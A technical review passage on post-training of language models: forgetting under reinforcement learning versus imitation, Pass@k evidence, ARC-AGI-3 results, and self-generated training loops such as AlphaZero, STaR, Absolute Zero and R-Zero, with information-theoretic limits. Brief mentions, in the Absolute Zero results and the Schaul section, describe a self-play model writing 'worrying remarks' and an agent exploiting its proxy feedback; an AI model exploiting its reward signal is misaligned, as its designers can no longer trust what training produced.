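Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of attempts and by method B in 20%, and gets it wrong in the other 20%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model then uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Measured by KL divergence from the original model, this is the smallest change that makes the model always right, at ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. If the model instead learns to copy a teacher who always uses B, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

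Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers and penalises wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions. The two that trained on the model's own current answers preserved old skills better than the two that used fixed data, whether or not they penalised mistakes.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. Many reinforcement-learning methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it usually made little difference. The age of the answers mattered more. Models still forgot a lot when they imitated correct answers they had written before training began, but they forgot much less when they wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. *On-Policy Replay for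 Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this to ordinary imitation by having the latest version of a model answer old questions and mixing the good answers into its training. Replaying low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the original examples, so the quality of the model's answers also matters.

Other experiments cast doubt on the explanation. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that comparisons of reinforcement learning with imitation usually change several things at once. They trained small student models to learn from larger teacher models, and varied only which model wrote the practice answers, how training compared the two models' probabilities, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points.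 At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. Training on its own answers did help the student generalise to harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

In their transfer studies, Huan and colleagues and Cheng, Huang and colleagues both used a learning rate for imitation 50 times the one they used for reinforcement learning. The two methods use the rate differently, so the ratio does not measure the effect, but larger steps could account for some of the damage they found after imitation. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for imitation, the model forgot less but learned the new task less well, even with more training. Piskorz and colleagues' student models avoided this trade-off, perhaps because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from just one finished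 solution.

Distance from the starting model may also be too simple a measure. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training runs moved a model almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one preserved 83% of its earlier ability and the other 95%. The experiment did not measure distance by KL divergence, so it does not refute Shenfeld and colleagues' result. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes another cause of forgetting, which is that a model trained by imitation also learns the style of the demonstrations, and this can disturb old skills even when every demonstration is correct. The paper's proof covers only a very simple model that outputs one token, but the explanation fits the stray "Wait" and "Hmm" in the resignation email.

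Reinforcement learning, as developers usually practise it, seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. Training on the model's own answers is probably part of the reason, but a high learning rate or a bad set of answers can undo the benefit.

### Existing knowledge or new skill

If training stays close to the starting model, it may mostly bring out what the model could already do. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite experiments in which mathematics scores rose after training on a single example, or even with random or incorrect rewards. Such rewards carry no useful information about mathematics, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

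Researchers often test this idea with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the untrained model catches up when it has many attempts, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model scored 90.0% and the trained model 83.3%.

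On other tasks, however, training expanded the range of problems that models could solve. On BoxNet, which the model rarely solved before training, its score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their trained models solved logic-grid puzzles that the base models failed to solve even with repeated attempts. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can teach new skills where pretraining gave little practice.

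Pass@k cannot settle whether training creates new strategies or makes rare ones more common. If training makes a one-in-a-million strategy common, it will look new in a test of 1,024 attempts. The AIME result is also fragile because it depends on two questions that the base model got right three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared solution methods directly and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But a method that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 16 attempts about 85% of the time.

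### Unfamiliar games

Tests built from new tasks are meant to reduce the benefit of earlier practice. ARC-AGI-3, the current version of one such test, puts a model in a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. At its release in March 2026, people new to the games could solve all 135, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

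The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, its score is the ratio of the actions a skilled first-time human player needed to the actions the model needed, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. A model can therefore solve many levels and still have a low score.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% by July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. In the December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though only with a special setup called a provider adapter. The winner of the separate competition scored 72.56%. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, which uses fixed visual puzzles, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

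These results show that AI systems can now work out the rules of games they have not seen, which was barely possible in March, but not how much of that ability came from training on something else. The setup alone can change a score greatly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material when its working memory filled up. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. Its weights had not changed, so the gain came from better use of skills it already had.

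Training on similar games is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and compares its result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with practice on similar games, although we can't tell from the test what Anthropic trained on.

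## How a system makes its own training data

A model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning makes part of its own training data, because it writes the solutions that earn rewards. The problems and their correct answers usually come from a fixed collection. In some systems, the model also invents the problems, grades the answers, or both.

### Problem, answer and grade

Each example in this kind of training has a problem, an attempted answer and a grade. Suppose the virtual assistant is learning to dispute parking fines. The problem is a driver's request, the answer is a letter to the council, and the grade is a score for the letter. If drivers send the requests and a lawyer scores the letters, only the letters are self-generated data. The assistant could also invent drivers and fines to practise on, or score its own letters.

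The source of the grade matters most, because the grade determines which answers training makes more likely. The most reliable source is a verifier, which checks an answer against something other than the model's opinion, for example by running code or checking a proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked these sources from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgement of its own work. It found that systems with stronger sources had shown more improvement. This is a pattern in published work, not an experimental result, and most of the papers were only months old.

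### Three earlier systems

AlphaZero made its training data for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, a method known as self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network estimates how good each move is and how the game is likely to end. A search then explores many possible continuations and uses them to revise the move probabilities. When the game is over, the rules give the result. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

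(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a.

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. p_a is the probability the network gives move a, and π_a is that move's probability after the search. The first part trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to copy the search. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, it keeps giving the network better moves to copy, even though nobody adds new games.

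AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

Self-play is harder to apply to language. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that a chess player can challenge an opponent only by finding a difficult position. A language model, however, can write a question that is hard to answer only because it is confusing, and no rule of language prevents this.

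*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used human-written problems and had the model supply the reasoning. The researchers started with ten worked examples, thousands of questions with known answers, and GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question and gave an answer. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to generate reasoning for the next round.

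Such a loop stalls once the model fails every remaining question, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each missed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model can work backwards to the reason that shoppers keep groceries in a cart until they pay. The researchers then deleted the hint, so the training example looked as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.

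On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. However, the method checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can enter the training set when the answer happens to be right. Each question has five options, so a random guess is right one time in five.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers as well as write them. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with people's rankings. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one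 less likely.

Before the model trained on its own grades, its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.94% of comparisons. The figure rose to 15.38% after one round of training and 20.44% after two. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect a style that language models prefer. The model's grades also agreed more closely with human rankings after training. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it make better use of what it already knew.

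### The Absolute Zero Reasoner, step by step

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, that invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. A Python interpreter serves as the verifier, running the code to check both the tasks and the solutions.

| System | Source of the problems | Source of the answers | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
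| AlphaZero (2017) | Positions from its own games | Its own moves, improved by search | The rules of the game |
| STaR (2022) | People | The model's own reasoning | Comparison with known answers |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | A separate, fixed model | The model | The model |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025) | The model | The model | The Python interpreter |

One model plays two roles, as a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. Every task comes from a triplet, which consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns for that input, so o = p(i). The solver has to work out a missing part of the triplet:

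- in deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input
- in abduction, it finds an input that makes the program return a given output
- in induction, it writes a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs

Suppose the proposer writes the following program and suggests the list [3, 1, 5, 4] as an input.

```
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > total:
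            total = total + n
    return total
```

The program goes through the list and adds a number only if it is larger than the total so far. It adds 3, skips 1, adds 5 to make 8, and skips 4.

The interpreter first checks that the task is valid. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use banned modules, such as those that generate random numbers or start other programs. It must also return the same value when the interpreter runs it again. Two matching runs can't prove that a program always behaves the same way, but banning these modules removes the most likely causes of variation.

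The example passes, and the interpreter's result, 8, becomes the correct answer. Because the proposer does not supply the answer, it cannot put a wrong one into the training data by mispredicting its program's output. These checks form the system's data gate, which filters self-made tasks before they enter the training set. Without a gate, the solver could train on tasks that have no definite answer. The gate does not test whether a task is worth practising, so a program that only returns its input would pass.

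In the deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list and should answer 8. If it adds up the whole list, it will answer 13, and the interpreter will mark it wrong. In the abduction task, the solver gets the program and the number 8 and has to find a list that produces it. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's list, so it accepts [3, 5] or [8] as well as the original.

For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs and a short message hinting at what the program does. The interpreter calculates the outputs. The solver is given the message and half of the input-output pairs, perhaps [3, 1, 5, 4] → 8 and [2, 2, 2] → 2. It might produce a program that adds the first number to the largest, or returns just one of them if they are equal. This fits both pairs, but for the hidden input [1, 2, 4] it returns 5 where the original program returns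 7, so the solver fails. The hidden pairs make it harder to succeed with a program that only fits the visible examples.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single triplet whose program returns its input unchanged. The model generated a stock of valid triplets before its weights changed. After that, the proposer's prompt for each new deduction or abduction task included six earlier examples and an instruction to produce something different. The system saved each valid task as a possible example for later rounds.

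The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The proposer also loses points for invalid tasks, but otherwise its reward depends on how difficult the task is. Both roles use the same weights, so a single update trains them together. It first puts each reward r on a common scale:

A = (r − μ)/σ.

μ is the average reward and σ the standard deviation for the same role and type of task, which makes six groups. Suppose half of the deduction answers are right and the others are wrong but in the right format. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.75, so A is (1 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all six groups shared one average, ordinary answers to an easy type of task would look good and the best answers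 to a hard type might look only average.

### Rewarding a useful task

To estimate how difficult a task is, the Absolute Zero Reasoner has the solver attempt it eight times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- 0, if p is 0 or 1
- 1 − p, otherwise.

If the solver predicts the output of the example program correctly in two of eight tries, the proposer receives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. With six successes it receives 0.25. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, which keeps practice near the edge of the solver's ability.

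Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as tasks of "moderate difficulty", but the formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, for a single success in eight. The small number of attempts helps to reconcile the two. A very hard task will often fail all eight times and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when q, the chance of success on each attempt, is about 26%. A task with a 5% chance of success fails all eight times about two-thirds of the time, so its average reward is only 0.29. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best value of q would fall to about 6%. The difficulty of the tasks the proposer learns to generate therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the formula.

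R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, introduced three months later, has no verifier. It starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn, one as proposer (which it calls the challenger) and the other as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. *Learning What to Practice*, a later system built on the same loop, uses the same reward for the proposer, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives as

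1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

Here p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is 0.5 when p is 0.25, peaks at 1 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0 when all attempts agree. One reason to put the peak at 0.5 is that an even split gives the solver the greatest contrast between answers that match the majority and answers that do not.

The two systems can score the same set of attempts differently. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer twice and the same wrong answer six times. The Absolute Zero Reasoner calculates a success rate of 25% and gives the proposer a reward of 0.75. R-Zero calculates 75% agreement, gives the proposer 0.5, and treats the wrong answer as correct. If four of the wrong answers agree with each other and the other two give a different wrong number, agreement falls to 50% and R-Zero's reward rises to 1, although the solver still gives the correct answer only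 twice.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner thus rewards tasks that the solver can do but usually gets wrong, while R-Zero rewards questions that leave the solver uncertain. The solver may be uncertain because a question is at the edge of its ability or because the question is badly written. R-Zero has some protection against badly written questions. As Dineen and colleagues describe it, the method gives no reward when agreement falls outside a set range, and the solver trains only on questions with agreement between 30% and 70%. Under that rule, the 25% case would earn nothing. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when a batch contains many similar questions.

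The project page for *R-Zero* reports that three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.18 to 54.69, though Dineen and colleagues note that progress levels off early.

### Performance of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao and colleagues tested their system on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which it had trained on. They compared it with models trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised for programming, averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model.

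The lead depends on the starting model. The version based on the general Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8, less than the 48.6 of another model that started from the same base and trained on 57,000 problems. For the coder model, self-made tasks worked better than 22,000 curated coding problems. Two models that started from it and trained on those problems averaged only 42.4 and 44.3. But self-made tasks did not replace direct practice in mathematics, where the coder version scored 39.1 and the best of the models trained on mathematics problems scored 45.8.

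Small differences in the averages may not be meaningful. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, and every model answered each question once, so one more correct AIME answer raises a model's overall average by almost 0.3 points.

Larger coder models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The two larger models started almost level, at 40.2 and 40.1, so a lower starting score does not explain the difference between them, but three models from one family are not enough to establish a trend. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on curated mathematics problems. The self-play version also occasionally wrote worrying remarks in its reasoning.

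Self-play on code transferred to mathematics, raising the average mathematics score by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coder model. The models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage. Four of the six code-trained models started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, one of which already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coder model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's gain of 15.2 points is still large by comparison. But the final scores of the two self-play models, 38.4 and 39.1, are not far above the instruction-tuned Qwen's 37.0. Much of the gain may therefore come from pretrained knowledge that practice brought out, as Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggested for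 other Qwen models.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, one at a time, from the version based on the general model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier examples for the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

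Most of the damage was in mathematics. Varied tasks and a changing set of examples mattered more than training the proposer, which added only 1.4 points overall. R-Zero found similar results, with the Qwen3-8B solver averaging 51.87 in mathematics with an untrained proposer and 53.39 after one round with a trained one. The reward formulas may matter more in longer runs, but in these experiments most of the benefit came from instructing a model to write varied tasks, without training it to do so.

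An independent replication, *reproducing absolute zero*, found that the solver's accuracy on unseen problems of the same kind rose by about ten points over 200 training passes. The proposer's reward stayed low until step 180, so the solver was probably learning long before the proposer became good at choosing tasks. The replicators limited the size of the programs so that the model could solve about a quarter of the starting problems. This helped the loop start, but it meant that people set the initial difficulty.

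### How much data "zero data" leaves out

The full titles of both *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* contain the words "zero data". For the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the phrase fairly describes one stage of training, self-play. In that stage, people supplied no problems, solutions or answers except one trivial starting program, and the model could have started without it.

The description does not fit the system as a whole, because its developers started with Qwen and Llama models that had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with random weights and could still play legal games, because the rules limited it to legal moves. A language model with random weights would almost never produce a working program, so the interpreter would reject nearly all of its output and the loop would have almost nothing to train on.

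Pretraining also influences what a model generates for its own practice. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), several models each wrote 1,000 requests without any examples to start from. The models produced clearly different kinds of request, which suggests that each drew on its own pretraining. Yu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of request in a set. The most varied model scored 12.0 without examples and 29.1 when its instructions drew on a whole set of human-written examples.

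People also chose Python, the three types of task, the reward formulas and the banned modules for the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They instructed the proposer to write programs that need several steps of reasoning, and suggested structures such as trees and graphs. Although these choices don't supply any answers, they reflect a good deal of human knowledge about what makes practice useful.

When Zhao and colleagues started the system with human-written exercises from LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, coding scores rose sooner but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower than in the normal system. This supports the narrower claim that a pretrained model can do without a human-written set of practice problems. In the abstract of the later conference version, Zhao and colleagues are more careful in one place, writing that the method uses no "external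 human or distillation data" (distillation is training on another model's outputs), but they still describe the system as trained entirely without external data.

The interpreter is another source of information from outside the model, because each program it runs returns a result that the model did not choose and may not have expected. R-Zero has no such source once it starts. Its questions, answers and grades all come from copies of the same model. This makes it a closed loop, a system that receives no new data or judgement from outside while it runs.

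### Documents, tools and tasks without clear answers

Many newer systems use more outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, in which a model writes questions that can be answered from passages in a large collection of documents. The virtual assistant could create practice disputes from a council's parking rules in this way and check each answer against the rules. The same paper presents R-Few, which shows R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and selects tasks of medium difficulty from both human and self-made problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives its proposer and solver a search tool, so they can create and answer questions that require several searches.

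Documents can supply facts that the model does not know, which an interpreter cannot do. But they also bring back the dependence on human writing that self-generated data was meant to reduce. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about SPICE.

Other systems practise using tools. *Agent0* trains two agents from the same base model, one to set increasingly difficult tasks and the other to solve them with tools. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) extends R-Zero to questions about images and identifies a problem with R-Zero's reward. The solver's uncertainty shows that a question is confusing, but not that a tool would help answer it. A blurred photograph might confuse the solver whether or not it can zoom in. A proposer rewarded only for confusing the solver may therefore never create good practice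 in using tools.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the proposer. A model with fixed weights rewrites tasks, and the current solver's results determine which versions to keep. This fits the earlier systems, where training the proposer helped only a little. Dineen and colleagues kept the trained proposer but blocked a random selection of tokens in each batch to stop it from repeating the same phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the average score of an eight-billion-weight solver from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered that of a four-billion-weight solver from 38.3 to 36.5. The method therefore needs a model that can still write sensible questions with fewer words.

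Tasks without a clear right answer are harder to use in such a loop. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role alongside the proposer and solver. *G-Zero* (2026) compares an answer written with a hint to one written without it, and trains the model to prefer the hinted answer. This resembles STaR's use of hints, except that there is no known answer to confirm that the hint worked. The paper proves that the model will improve under certain conditions, but one of them is that the hinted answer really is better in nearly all the training pairs.

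QueST, a system by Song and colleagues, creates training data each time a user asks a question. It writes five similar problems with solutions, trains the model on them to make a small temporary change, and then answers the original question. For example, a request to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k) led to practice on (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11). QueST raised scores by an average of 6.44 percentage points across six models and seven mathematics benchmarks. It does not check the practice solutions, so the model may be learning from some that are wrong. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored only 24.66%, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 36.59%. This suggests that the test conditions held some models back, and part of the gain may come from correcting that.

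Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found that most are still in areas where a machine can check the answer. Longer tasks are difficult even when the final result can be tested. A software project involves design, coding and testing, and a failure at the end does not show which stage caused it. A reward for the finished program therefore gives little guidance about earlier decisions.

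### Use at leading laboratories

Large companies have taken part in this research from the beginning. AlphaZero came from DeepMind, Self-Rewarding Language Models came mostly from researchers at Meta, and R-Zero involved a Tencent laboratory. Producing mathematics problems in bulk, as Transformer described, also uses self-generated data, but it does not require a proposer that adapts to the solver over many rounds.

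Chen, Wang and Qu warn that outsiders can see only what AI laboratories choose to publish, and that this hides more about the most advanced systems than about others. The results for the Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero come from models of at most 14 billion weights. They show that such loops can work at that size, but not how much the loops have contributed to the largest current models.

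## Whether a closed loop can learn anything new

R-Zero is a closed loop in which all the training data come from the model, yet training raised its mathematics scores. This is consistent with the theorem that processing data cannot add information about the world, because the theorem does not cover everything that people mean by learning. Many other loops that seem closed also get information from outside.

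### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a council allows either 14 or 28 days to appeal against a parking fine, and the virtual assistant has no evidence about which. If the two are equally likely, the assistant lacks one bit of information, the amount needed to decide between them. It could write a million practice appeals, half with each deadline, and train on them all without getting closer to the right answer.

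Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here X could be the deadline, Y the assistant's answer and Z anything the assistant produces from that answer. If the answer it learned in pretraining has an 80% chance of being right, that answer carries about 0.28 bits of information about the deadline, and repeating it in a thousand practice letters cannot add more.

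Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a whole loop. P_t stands for the weights at round t, and X for the ability the model is meant to acquire. The model generates data from its weights and some random noise, so the data contain no more information about X than the weights do. Training then produces new weights from the old weights and the data, which gives

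I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X).

The result holds for any method of generating data and training on it, provided that neither step uses outside information about X. New documents would violate that assumption, as would checking answers against known correct ones.

The argument is decisive for facts like the deadline. A closed loop cannot discover a new bus fare or the result of an experiment if its weights contain no trace of it.

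### Knowledge a model cannot yet use

The inequality limits information but does not limit performance. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong every time. Each answer contains a full bit of information about the right answer, because reversing it always gives the right one. Training the model to reverse its answers would raise accuracy from 0% to 100% without adding any information in this sense, although something would still have to prompt a loop to make the change.

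The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules alone. AlphaZero had the rules from the start but played badly until it had trained on its own games. Those games let it use some of the information the rules already implied, but they added no new information about chess.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make this distinction precise for a learner with limited memory and computing time. Among all the models P that the learner could run, they take the one that minimises

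|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

In this formula, X is the data and |P| is the length of the model's description. The other term is the average information still needed to specify the data given the model's predictions. At the minimum, |P| measures the structure the learner can extract and reuse, and the other term measures what still looks random to it. The split depends on the learner. For example, a program that can calculate pi predicts its digits perfectly, even though they look random to a program that can only count how often each digit occurs.

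Limited computing power also lets a model set itself hard problems with little computation. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is quick, but finding the two factors of 10,403 takes much longer. A proposer that starts with the factors therefore gets both a difficult question and its answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's abduction tasks, in which the solver works back from an output to an input, use the same asymmetry.

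Such problems are useful only if the solver sometimes succeeds. A code that nobody can break has an answer, but a solver can't distinguish it from noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks should get harder as the solver improves. They also accept that the finite information a loop starts with ultimately limits it if it receives no outside data, so their reply to the argument explains only how a closed loop can improve for a time.

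### What a verifier adds

In a loop with a verifier, the training signal no longer comes only from the model. If an attempt has probability p of passing, the verdict supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A task with a 25% success rate gives about 0.81 bits per attempt, and one with a 50% success rate gives a full bit. At 5% the figure is only 0.29, and a task that the solver always or never gets right gives nothing. This is another reason for rewarding a proposer for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

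These quantities are small. A thousand tasks with eight attempts each, at a 25% success rate, yield at most about 6,500 bits, less than a kilobyte. But each bit can determine which of two complete solutions is worth repeating, and the model has already written both. An interpreter that returns a program's output can supply more information than a pass or fail, because a list of numbers is harder to guess.

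A verifier provides information only about what it checks. Running code in a Python interpreter can correct a model's mistakes about Python, but it can't reveal a council's deadline. R-Zero uses a vote among the solver's own answers instead. When the answers are split evenly between two options, the vote resolves one bit of uncertainty about which answer will win, but it doesn't show which answer is true.

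### When checking is easier than solving

Finding a number x for which x³ − 2x = 21 takes some trial and error, but it is quick to check that 3 works, because 27 − 6 = 21. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce good answers and its ability to recognise them the generation–verification gap. A model with such a gap can improve even if it checks its own answers.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right and, when it checks them, accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, it keeps 100 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so 80% of the answers it keeps are right. If training makes the model match those data, its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the weights already contained the information, but the model was using it only to check answers, not to write them.

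The result of another round depends on why the wrong answers passed the check. If each one had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, a second round would raise accuracy to 80/(80 + 5), or about 94%. But if the check always misses the same mistakes, only those mistakes remain after the first round, so the model accepts everything it writes and its accuracy stays at 80%. The second outcome seems likely whenever one misunderstanding causes both the mistake and the failure to notice it.

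The size of the gap also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues expect a large gap in mathematics, almost none in correcting grammar, and perhaps a reversed one in health care, where judging an answer can be harder than giving it. Chen, Wang and Qu report in their survey that language models without outside feedback have largely failed to correct their own reasoning, and have sometimes made it worse. Unaided checking still helps somewhat with explicit requirements, such as a word limit. They also cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and corrected meaning less consistently. These findings concern models that revise an answer without changing their weights. A loop that trained on the revised answers would probably inherit the same weakness.

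### Sharpening

Some researchers think self-training mostly makes a model more strongly favour answers it was already inclined to give, an effect they call sharpening. Sharpening does not happen if a model imitates a fair sample of its own output. For example, a model that uses method A for 75% of problems and method B for 25% will produce training data in the same proportions, so training on that data changes nothing on average.

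But developers rarely use a fair sample. They often set a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. With two options, a temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model learns to match its data each time, three rounds of training raise method A's share from 75% to about 83%, then 90%, then 96%. Accuracy therefore rises from 75% to 96% without outside help if A is the right method, but falls from 25% to 4% if B is right.

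There is evidence that much of the improvement in language models is of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning with a verifier mainly makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it could already produce. They also cite a study in which accuracy on the first attempt rose while variety and performance on unfamiliar problems fell. The earlier AIME result, where untrained Qwen overtook its trained version when both had 1,024 attempts, fits this pattern.

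Loops can do more than sharpen. AlphaZero started from random weights, so it had hardly any good play to sharpen. A loop with a verifier can also make a model more likely to give an answer it rarely gives. If the model initially prefers A but B is right, and the verifier rejects A, all the accepted data will use B.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more optimistic about closed systems in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). The paper describes a learning agent inside a system with no inputs or outputs. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot send that judgement back in, so the agent has to learn from a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the observer wants. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired ability if its feedback, coverage and scale are adequate.

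Feedback must contain enough information to learn from and stay aligned with the observer's judgement throughout training. Because the agent has no way to correct the feedback it learns from, the designers have to get it right at the start. A signal that worked well early on may still fail once the agent finds ways to exploit it.

Coverage requires the agent's experience to include enough of the cases the observer cares about. Good feedback cannot guarantee this, because a verifier can only approve answers the agent has produced. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a method on each attempt, it has only about a 0.1% chance of producing it in a thousand attempts. A recursive system must also keep its data varied, or it could lose rare cases from one round to the next.

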